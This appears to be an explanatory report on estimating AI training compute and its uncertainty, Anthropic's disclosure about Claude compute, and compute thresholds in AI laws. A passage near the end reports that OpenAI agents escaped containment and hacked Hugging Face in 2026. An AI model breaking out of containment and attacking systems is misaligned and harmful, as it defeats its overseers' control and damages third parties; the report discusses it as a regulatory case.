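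Because the formula squares the logarithms, the least certain input dominates the combined uncertainty. Learning the exact utilization would lower the combined factor only from 1.85 to 1.75, while learning the exact number of chips would lower it to 1.5.

The factors for chips and duration match the ranges Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, but those are 80% intervals. Raising an 80% factor to the power of 1.28 converts it to a 90% factor, so 1.6 becomes 1.83 and 1.35 becomes 1.47. The combined factor then rises from 1.85 to 2.1.

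When the inputs have different distributions or enter the formula in a complicated way, analysts use simulation. For training costs, Cottier and colleagues drew a random value for each input, calculated the cost, repeated this many times, and took the middle 90% of the results as the interval. They used normal distributions for utilization and the depreciation rate, and log-normal distributions for everything else. They judged the price of a chip to be accurate within a factor of 2 for Nvidia hardware, and the number of chip-hours within a factor of 3. Combining just those two with the formula above gives a factor of 3.7, close to their simulated interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so the other inputs add little to the uncertainty.

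### Errors that move together

The formula fails if the errors are correlated. A developer with a larger cluster can finish a run sooner, so an overestimate of the chip count may go with an underestimate of the duration. A correlation of −0.5 between the two errors would lower the combined factor in the example from 1.85 to 1.6, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 2.1.

Estimates that share a source can make weak evidence look strong. If three analysts independently estimate a model's compute, each to within a factor of 3, the geometric mean of their figures is accurate to within a factor of 1.9. If all three relied on the same press report, the mean is still only accurate to within a factor of 3. Most analysts of GPT-4, for example, relied on one leak.

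Estimates that build on other estimates inherit their errors. The startup Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would put that at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so any error in the GPT-4 figure would carry over in full. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, the amount Inflection had reported for the earlier Inflection-2, because the newer model did better on a range of benchmarks. It is reasonable to assume that the better model used at least as much compute, but better methods could also have raised the scores.

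A shared error matters less for comparisons between models. If frontier developers achieve 45% utilization where analysts assume 35%, every estimate based on hardware is about 22% too low, but the ratios between models are unaffected. The total across models is also about 22% too low, however many it includes.

### Two estimates of one model: Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google said it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in several data centers. It didn't say how many chips it used or for how long. Epoch AI made one estimate from the known hardware details and another from benchmark scores, and combined them into a figure of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

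The standard way to combine independent estimates is to average their logarithms, weighting each by 1 / (ln f)², where f is its 90% factor, so that estimates with narrower intervals count for more. Epoch AI's list gives only the combined figure, so the inputs here are illustrative. In this example, the hardware implies 6 × 10^25 FLOP with a 90% factor of 3, and the benchmark scores imply 3.5 × 10^25 with a factor of 4. Errors in Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation averaged a factor of 2.2, which implies a 90% factor of roughly 4.

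The weights are 0.83 for the hardware and 0.52 for the scores, or 61% and 39% of the total. The weighted average of the logarithms corresponds to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The combined factor comes from

ln F = 1 / √(0.83 + 0.52) = 0.86

which makes F about 2.4, narrower than either input. The interval is 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. Many other pairs of inputs would also give a result near 5 × 10^25, so the match doesn't reveal which ones Epoch AI used.

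The gain in precision from combining the two estimates is real only if they are independent. The hardware estimate and the test-score estimate probably are, because an error in the chip count has no effect on test scores. They would not be if an analyst adjusted a guessed training time until the hardware estimate matched the test-score estimate.

Growth trends offer a weaker third check. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3's compute in 2020 to December 2023, which gave 4 × 10^25 FLOP at fourfold growth a year and 8 × 10^25 at fivefold. The estimate falls between these figures, but Epoch AI had fitted the growth rates to data that included Gemini Ultra. When it used only models from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models it counted. Those rates would put Gemini Ultra between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

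### When two estimates contradict each other

Before averaging two estimates, an analyst should check that the gap between them is plausible. Nine times in ten, it should be no larger than a factor G, where

ln G = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)²)

In the Gemini example, G is 5.9 and the two figures differ by a factor of 1.7, so averaging them is fine. For GPT-4.5, the hardware estimate has an uncertainty factor of 2.1 and the benchmark estimate about 4, so G is 4.8. The figures, 2.3 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, differ by a factor of 3.6, so they also pass the check, and averaging them gives 1.7 × 10^26 with an uncertainty factor of 1.9. But Epoch AI's later timeline for the Goodyear data center is a specific reason to doubt the chip count. An analyst should revise that count, or at least widen its range, before averaging.

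The formula gives misleading answers when two estimates fail the check. Suppose one method gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another 2 × 10^26, each with a factor of 1.5. G is then 1.8, but the estimates differ by a factor of 10. Their average would be 6.3 × 10^25, with an interval of 4.7 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25, which lies entirely outside both original intervals. At least one method must contain a mistake, and the analyst should look for it. Common mistakes include counting all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters instead of only the active ones, and matching a utilization rate to the wrong number format. Until the analyst finds the mistake, a range spanning both intervals, 1.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, describes the evidence better than the average.

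### Models with no estimate at all

Intervals describe the error in the figures a database contains, so even a database with well-calibrated intervals can mislead if it omits models that would change the overall picture. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might belong on the list but lacked confirmed training details, including Claude 3 and OpenAI's video model Sora. It also noted that developers may train large models without announcing them.

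The missing models are not a random sample. When Rahman and colleagues included the unconfirmed models in their ranking of organizations, Anthropic and Alibaba moved up. Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's list, eight have no compute figure, all from OpenAI or Google.

Leaving out secret models can bias an estimated growth trend. Suppose the largest run in each of four successive years takes 1, 4, 16 and 64 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fourfold growth a year. If the last run is secret and the largest known run that year took 20 × 10^25 FLOP, the known runs would show growth of only 2.7-fold a year, even if every figure is correct. The bias could also go the other way if secret models used less compute than outsiders assume. Listing the models without figures, as Rahman and colleagues did, at least shows readers how much is missing.

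### Whether the intervals are well calibrated

90% intervals are well calibrated if about nine in ten of them contain the true value. Checking this requires many models whose true compute became known independently of the estimate, and few such models exist.

When Epoch AI tested benchmark imputation on models with known compute, all seven estimates were within a factor of 4.6 of the true value, and five were within a factor of 3. If errors were as large as the "speculative" label implies, the chance of all seven falling within a factor of 4.6 would be only about 1%. The range implied by that label therefore looks too wide for this kind of estimate. The evidence is thin, though, because four of the seven estimates are for Llama models, so their errors aren't independent, and the test included no closed models.

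For costs, the only evidence that the intervals are accurate comes from two models that Cottier and colleagues could check. The true cost was about 1.5 times their amortized estimate for BLOOM and 2.8 times for OPT-175B, both within the interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. This is weak evidence, since intervals that were right only half the time would pass such a test one time in four. The test also left out much of the uncertainty that the interval is supposed to cover, because the computing resources behind both models were known, whereas for closed models the number of chip-hours is one of the two largest sources of error.

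Disclosures by closed developers would be a better test. Anthropic's McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, IT之家 reported. McCandlish gave a ceiling for most of the year's models but no figures for individual ones, so nobody can count how many intervals contained the true value. If the statement is right, the errors are mostly in one direction, which suggests that the estimates share an assumption, perhaps that Anthropic needs as much compute as other developers to reach the same performance. Each interval would then be centered too high, and averaging more estimates that make the same assumption would narrow the combined interval without moving it closer to the true value.

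## How the estimates compare with what companies later disclosed

Closed developers rarely disclose figures that outsiders can check their estimates against. The strongest test so far came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that many took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the figure in a post the same day.

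### Anthropic's explanation

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Without that clarification, Anthropic's figure could have covered pretraining alone, and the totals could have been much higher.

Kaplan attributed the low figures to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run, and without slowing its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

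Anthropic has far more compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. At 35% utilization, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Spread over 90 days, the run would need about 37,000 H100s, or 3% of the fleet. Renting that compute at $2 per H100-hour would cost about $160 million. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If final runs took the same share of Anthropic's R&D compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the company could have paid for nearly four runs of 10^26 FLOP that quarter. Either final runs now take a smaller share, or Anthropic spends much of the money on a few larger runs.

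### The Claude Opus estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It had no direct evidence about the training run, so it worked upward from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that it thought had probably taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It thought Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model and put it at 5 × 10^25. Opus 4 was larger still, so Epoch AI gave it a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The published figure is above the geometric midpoint of that range, which is 10^26.

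McCandlish's statement is about models from 2026, so it doesn't cover Opus 4. It would apply indirectly if Anthropic built the later Opus models on the same pretrained base and included that base in their totals, since the base would then have to be under 10^26. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did. Even if it did, Epoch AI's figure might be only about 1.5 times too high, and much of its range would still be possible.

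The statement is a harder test of Vladimir Nesov's guess that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had estimated the models' size from their prices and Anthropic's probable profit, since a larger model needs more chip time to generate each token. Replying to backslashN after the disclosure, Nesov changed four assumptions, and the table shows both versions. Total tokens and compute follow from the other rows, using 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

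| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60% to 70% | about 40% |
| Size of the training cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

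The revised run needs half the chips but only a quarter of the FLOP, because an H100 performs half as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP8. Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to be 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, instead of the usual two, which suggested that developers were moving to FP8. The revised estimate also uses a lower serving utilization, because a smaller model would be cheaper to run and Anthropic's profit margin would look too high unless its chips did less work per hour than Nesov had thought.

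The revised numbers fit under the ceiling, but so would many other combinations. With r training tokens per active parameter, compute is about 6 × r × N², where N is the number of active parameters. With Nesov's original 120 tokens per parameter, the model could have had up to 370 billion active parameters. With the original 650 billion parameters, Anthropic could have trained on up to 39 tokens per parameter. We can't tell from a single upper limit which assumption was wrong. If these models are among the many that took "considerably less" compute, even the revised figure is too high.

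### Whether Mythos and Fable exceed 10^26

Faisal presents the disclosure as evidence that outsiders had overestimated the biggest models, but McCandlish spoke only of "most" models. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably does too.

A rough count supports this reading. Five releases could be above 10^26 (Mythos Preview, three versions of Fable, and Opus 5.5), and six could be below it (Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5.0, Sonnet 5.5, and Haiku 5.5). "Most" would therefore be true even if all five in the first group exceeded the threshold. The margin is only one release, and it would change if Anthropic counted versions of Mythos and Fable separately or included other small models.

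Mythos's price is one sign that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Five times Nesov's revised size for Opus would be 2.25 trillion active parameters. To stay under 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could have trained a model of that size on at most about 7.4 trillion tokens, little more than half of what the leak gave for GPT-4 in 2023, which is hard to believe of a frontier model in 2026. But Anthropic may charge more for Mythos because it is better or because chips are scarce, so the model may be much less than five times as large.

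Estimates from hardware are higher. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, assuming the run used 300 megawatts of chips for three months in FP8 at 40% utilization. Each leading company had one to two gigawatts in late 2025, so the run would have used 15% to 30% of the developer's total capacity. Final runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. With 7% of 1.5 gigawatts, and BF16 instead of FP8, the same calculation gives about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still above 10^26 and close to the 3 × 10^26 that Nesov uses as an example for the first version of Fable. Anthropic's largest models therefore probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, but this is not certain because none of these figures comes from Anthropic.

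McCandlish's statement also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. Kaplan's loss chart includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last of them is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic gave no compute figure for any of them.

### What Anthropic counted

Even for the models below the line, the total depends on how Anthropic counts compute used for other models. Nesov suspects that Anthropic keeps pretraining the same base model between releases. If so, a model could fall below the line only because Anthropic counted the additional training but not the original run, which Epoch AI's rule would include.

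Distillation could matter as much. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the model behind Mythos. If a teacher with 2.25 trillion active parameters ran on a quarter of the 27 trillion tokens in the revised Opus guess, its inference would add 3 × 10^25 FLOP, raising the total from 7.3 × 10^25 to just over 10^26. If the teacher ran on all 27 trillion, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^26. Anthropic hasn't said whether it counts the compute for a teacher's inference or for generating synthetic data, which Kaplan describes as a major use of compute.

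Anthropic also has a stake in how people read the figure. Since June it has argued that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high, and McCandlish presented the disclosure as support for a lower threshold. Low totals also make the company look efficient to investors and customers. However, the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and McCandlish expected a lower threshold to affect it more than most developers, IT之家 reports. The ceiling is unlikely to be outright false, since some regulators can see compute figures, but Anthropic could have chosen the wording and counting rule that best suited its argument.

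McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If so, outsiders could be overestimating the training compute and cost of Claude models without making the same mistake about OpenAI's or Google's models.

### Earlier corrections and cross-checks

Anthropic had corrected an outsider's estimate downward before. In early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Anthropic then told him that the model was not that large and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) reposted. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with this correction but does not independently confirm it, because Epoch AI based the estimate on Anthropic's comments about cost.

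Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would have used only about three times that estimate, so the prediction looks too high for most of the 2026 models. Dario Amodei's forecast of training runs costing close to $1 billion in 2024 was also far above the few tens of millions of dollars he later reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from that year.

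Another check uses Inflection's statement that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute used to train GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 took the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI recorded for it, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 19% above Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4, which is close given that OpenAI has never disclosed the model's training compute.

The agreement is weaker evidence if Inflection took its GPT-4 figure from the 2023 leak, as Epoch AI's estimate in effect does. Inflection would then have divided its own compute by the leaked 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 40% would be evidence only about Inflection-2.5's compute. Taken literally, 40% of the leaked figure would mean that Inflection built a better model with about 15% less compute than its previous one. Epoch AI's preference for the higher number makes little difference here, but it rests on the rule that a better model from the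 same company took at least as much compute, which Anthropic's disclosure undermines.

### Where the errors come from

**Outdated efficiency assumptions** make estimates based on performance too high. The usual assumption, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. That rate may be badly outdated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the decline from 2023 to 2025, including post-training, was 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Matching Llama 3.1 405B a year after its release would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the threefold rate, but 2.4 × 10^24 at 16-fold and 6 × 10^23 at 60-fold.

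A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 produce most of that result, because their developers made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. Even if the commenter is right and the general rate is lower, benchmark imputation will tend to overestimate the compute of any developer whose methods are much better than those behind its reference models, such as Llama 3. GPT-4.5 may be an exception, since its test scores imply less compute than the hardware evidence does.

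**Confusing capacity with use** also makes estimates too high, because a run may not use all the available capacity. Epoch AI's list relies partly on capacity for several models with no compute figure. It includes GPT-4.1, for example, because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. That is reasonable evidence that a run could have been large, but Anthropic had enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP many times over, and most of its models took less. Capacity estimates can also be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI's first count of Trainium2 chips was too high, and its count of Blackwell chips was too low.

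**Trend-following** has recently produced overestimates, though it will produce underestimates if developers start scaling up faster than before. Extending Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the frontier's fivefold annual growth gives 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 for November. Mythos or Fable might have kept up with that growth, but most Claude models did not. The trend describes the largest runs by any company, so analysts overshoot when they apply it to every new model. OpenAI's old pattern of hundredfold increases was even more misleading, since it implied a GPT-5 run roughly 20 times the size of Epoch AI's median estimate.

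An estimate that relies on a single report, such as the GPT-4 leak, could be too high or too low. Wrong assumptions about number format can also push estimates either way. Nesov's switch from assuming FP8 to assuming BF16 halved the estimated FLOP for a given number of chip-hours, while assuming BF16 for a run that used FP8 would make the estimate too low.

Companies' published corrections may exaggerate how often outsiders guess too high. Anthropic contacted Mollick about an overestimate, but a company that wants to look efficient has little reason to correct an estimate that is too low. xAI, by contrast, advertises how large its clusters are, and Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 imply unusually high utilization. The evidence that outsiders overestimate training compute is therefore fairly good for Claude models but weak for other companies' models.

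## Laws that use compute thresholds, and the arguments for and against them

Several laws give AI developers extra duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed amount, called a compute threshold. An estimate that is off by a factor of two can therefore change whether a model appears to fall under a law.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
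| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
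| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Get a license to export the parameters of closed models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |

### What the EU counts

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because it has very many users.

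Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, whereas the rule that Erben and colleagues propose leaves most synthetic data out. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate training text, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the model above the EU threshold, but it would be below if only the training counted.

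Developers may use any method of estimation if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. That is much stricter than Epoch AI's "confident" label, which allows a factor of 3, but it still leaves uncertainty near the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few modifications are that large, so most companies that adapt an open model for their own use don't take on these duties.

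### What California and New York count

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or the compute of a teacher model in distillation, so lawyers could reach different totals for the same model.

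A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law sets no particular safety standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

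The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition than the current law, and would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

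These laws took the 10^26 threshold from US federal policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 also used 10^26 to define what Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call "controlled models". No developer had to comply with the framework's limits on these models, because two days before most of the rules were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework.

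### Who does the counting

Under all of these laws, developers count their own training compute. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, and the guidelines ask developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run begins. Developers must also document the training compute, training time and energy used, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office if asked. The Office must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list doesn't have to include each model's training compute.

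California requires less disclosure. Reports under SB 53 don't have to include a FLOP figure, so each developer decides for itself whether its model is above the threshold, and even the state may never see the number. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify the claims. It lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make in implementing it.

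### What a regulator can do with an outside estimate

Regulators can use outside estimates to decide which developers to question. If Epoch AI estimates that a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and its developer has not notified the European Commission, the Commission has a good reason to request the model's documentation. The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission to a model they suspect of posing systemic risk and could use an estimate as part of their case.

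An outside estimate is weak proof that a model exceeded a compute threshold. Suppose someone estimates that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If such estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true figure 90% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that the model is above the threshold. If the estimate is "speculative", with a factor of 31 instead of 3, the chance is about 63%. To be 95% sure, a regulator would need an estimate three times the threshold in the first case and 31 times in the second. Relying on such estimates is risky. Some outsiders had put Claude models well above 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models of the year took less than that.

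Estimates are more useful when lawmakers choose or revise a threshold. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. For these decisions, errors in individual estimates matter less than whether the estimates are too high as a group. A regulator that believed outsiders' figures for Claude could have concluded that 10^26 covered nearly all frontier models when it did not.

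### Does compute track capability?

The case for a threshold starts from the scaling laws. If more training compute makes models more capable, models above a high threshold should include the ones most likely to be dangerous. But Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, and some small ones could be dangerous, though other laws partly deal with those. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but mainly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take safety measures before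 training.

A fixed threshold also becomes a worse proxy for capability as methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that it will miss new models that are just as powerful but need less compute, and will still catch old, inefficient ones. How quickly this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate that Reason Foundation cites, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about four and a half years. The same drop would take about two years at the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI's researchers have measured for pretraining, and about ten months at 16-fold a year, the low end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate.

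Supporters of thresholds can reply that better methods help everyone. The richest developers can combine them with the largest clusters, so the most capable models should still be among those trained with the most compute, and a threshold kept near the top of the compute range will still cover them. This argument was good while developers used better methods in increasingly large training runs, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with some models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI also probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

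Lawmakers could instead update the number. SB 53 builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which came from a group of researchers that Newsom convened after the veto. The report recommended that lawmakers also be ready to replace the metric if it stops working. But annual reviews are slow compared with a tenfold drift in ten months, and in California any change needs a new law.

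### Is compute known before release?

Developers have to reserve chips, so they plan training runs months ahead and can tell a regulator the approximate compute before the model exists. Safety testing can't start until there is a model to test. A compute threshold can therefore bring a developer under the law while there is still time to prepare, which makes compute attractive as a first filter even to people who think it is a poor measure of risk.

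A developer's training plan is a less reliable guide to whether a model will cross a compute threshold than it was when pretraining made up nearly all the compute. A model that took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain passes 10^26 if reinforcement learning adds 43% more, and the developer may not decide how much to add until it sees how well the training is going. SB 53 also counts training done after release, so a model could cross the threshold months after customers started using it.

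Some capability comes from compute that isn't counted toward any threshold, such as the compute reasoning models use to think longer. Regulators can't predict this capability from the training total, but the developer can test for it once the model is ready.

### Is compute hard to hide?

One argument for compute thresholds is that large training runs are hard to hide, because they need thousands of scarce chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. This is a strong argument for companies without enough chips, which can't secretly train a model above the threshold. It is much weaker for companies that have enough, because a run above the threshold may use only a small share of their chips. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken up only about 3% of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, too few to stand out in satellite images.

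A large developer could therefore understate its training compute with little risk that outsiders would notice, though it would have to keep its own engineers quiet, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain violations. Lawful choices about how to count compute are probably a bigger problem than lying. A developer could train a very large model for internal use and then distill it into a smaller one for customers. The large model would count under SB 53, because the law covers models that a company trains as well as those it sells. The smaller one might fall below the threshold even though it had learned many of the same skills.

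A threshold based on cost has similar weaknesses. SB 1047 would have covered only models that passed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so the cost test would have made no difference. If the price fell below about $1.25 an hour, a model could pass the compute threshold but cost too little for the law to cover it.

### The dispute over 10^26 in 2026

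In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

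Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argues, according to IT之家, that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the law. He may be right, but Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his claim must depend on what OpenAI or the state has disclosed. The law's definition of an incident could also have excluded the hack. Most of the critical safety incidents that SB 53 lists involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and hacking a website need not involve any of them. If the definition did exclude the hack, a lower compute threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report it.

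Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which it called a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. At the same rental price, a run of that size costs about $16 million. Many companies could afford that, so the restriction to large developers matters a lot. With SB 53's $500 million revenue test still in place, a start-up that trained such a model would not face the heaviest duties. The new threshold would also match the EU's, which developers that sell in Europe already have to check their models against.

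A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover the Claude models that a 10^26 threshold misses, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But the lower threshold may not work for long. Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP per run, and if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability 16-fold each year, the capabilities that now take 10^26 FLOP would soon take less than 10^25.

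For that reason, McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as at the size of single runs. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed pretraining loss as a common limit, but according to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Compute is harder to manipulate than loss but easier than a capability index. Using fewer FLOP normally makes a model worse, unless the developer moves the work into something that the law doesn't count, such as generating synthetic data. Capability tests need a trained model, so they can't replace a compute threshold as an early filter.

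California may also move away from using size to decide which companies have duties. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a proposed power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These proposals followed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September. SB 53's threshold remains 10^26 for now.

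### Agreements between countries

Some proposals for international agreements to slow AI development depend on governments monitoring large clusters of chips. In the LessWrong thread about Anthropic's disclosure, the commenter backslashN calls the news really bad for most of these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would make improvements in training methods public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that a secret project would be easier than the designers assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

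At 35% utilization, a secret project could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year with about 9,000 H100s. These would need roughly 16 megawatts, about a twentieth of the estimated capacity of Huawei's AI buildings at Horinger. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds, 3,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The project would also save much of the compute that developers normally spend on experiments, because under Plan A it could read the results of other developers' experiments.

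Vladimir Nesov disagrees that the disclosure changes so much, because the models that matter most for an agreement may be the ones above 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods developed since then need only a third as much compute for the same result, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 9,000 H100s 15 years.

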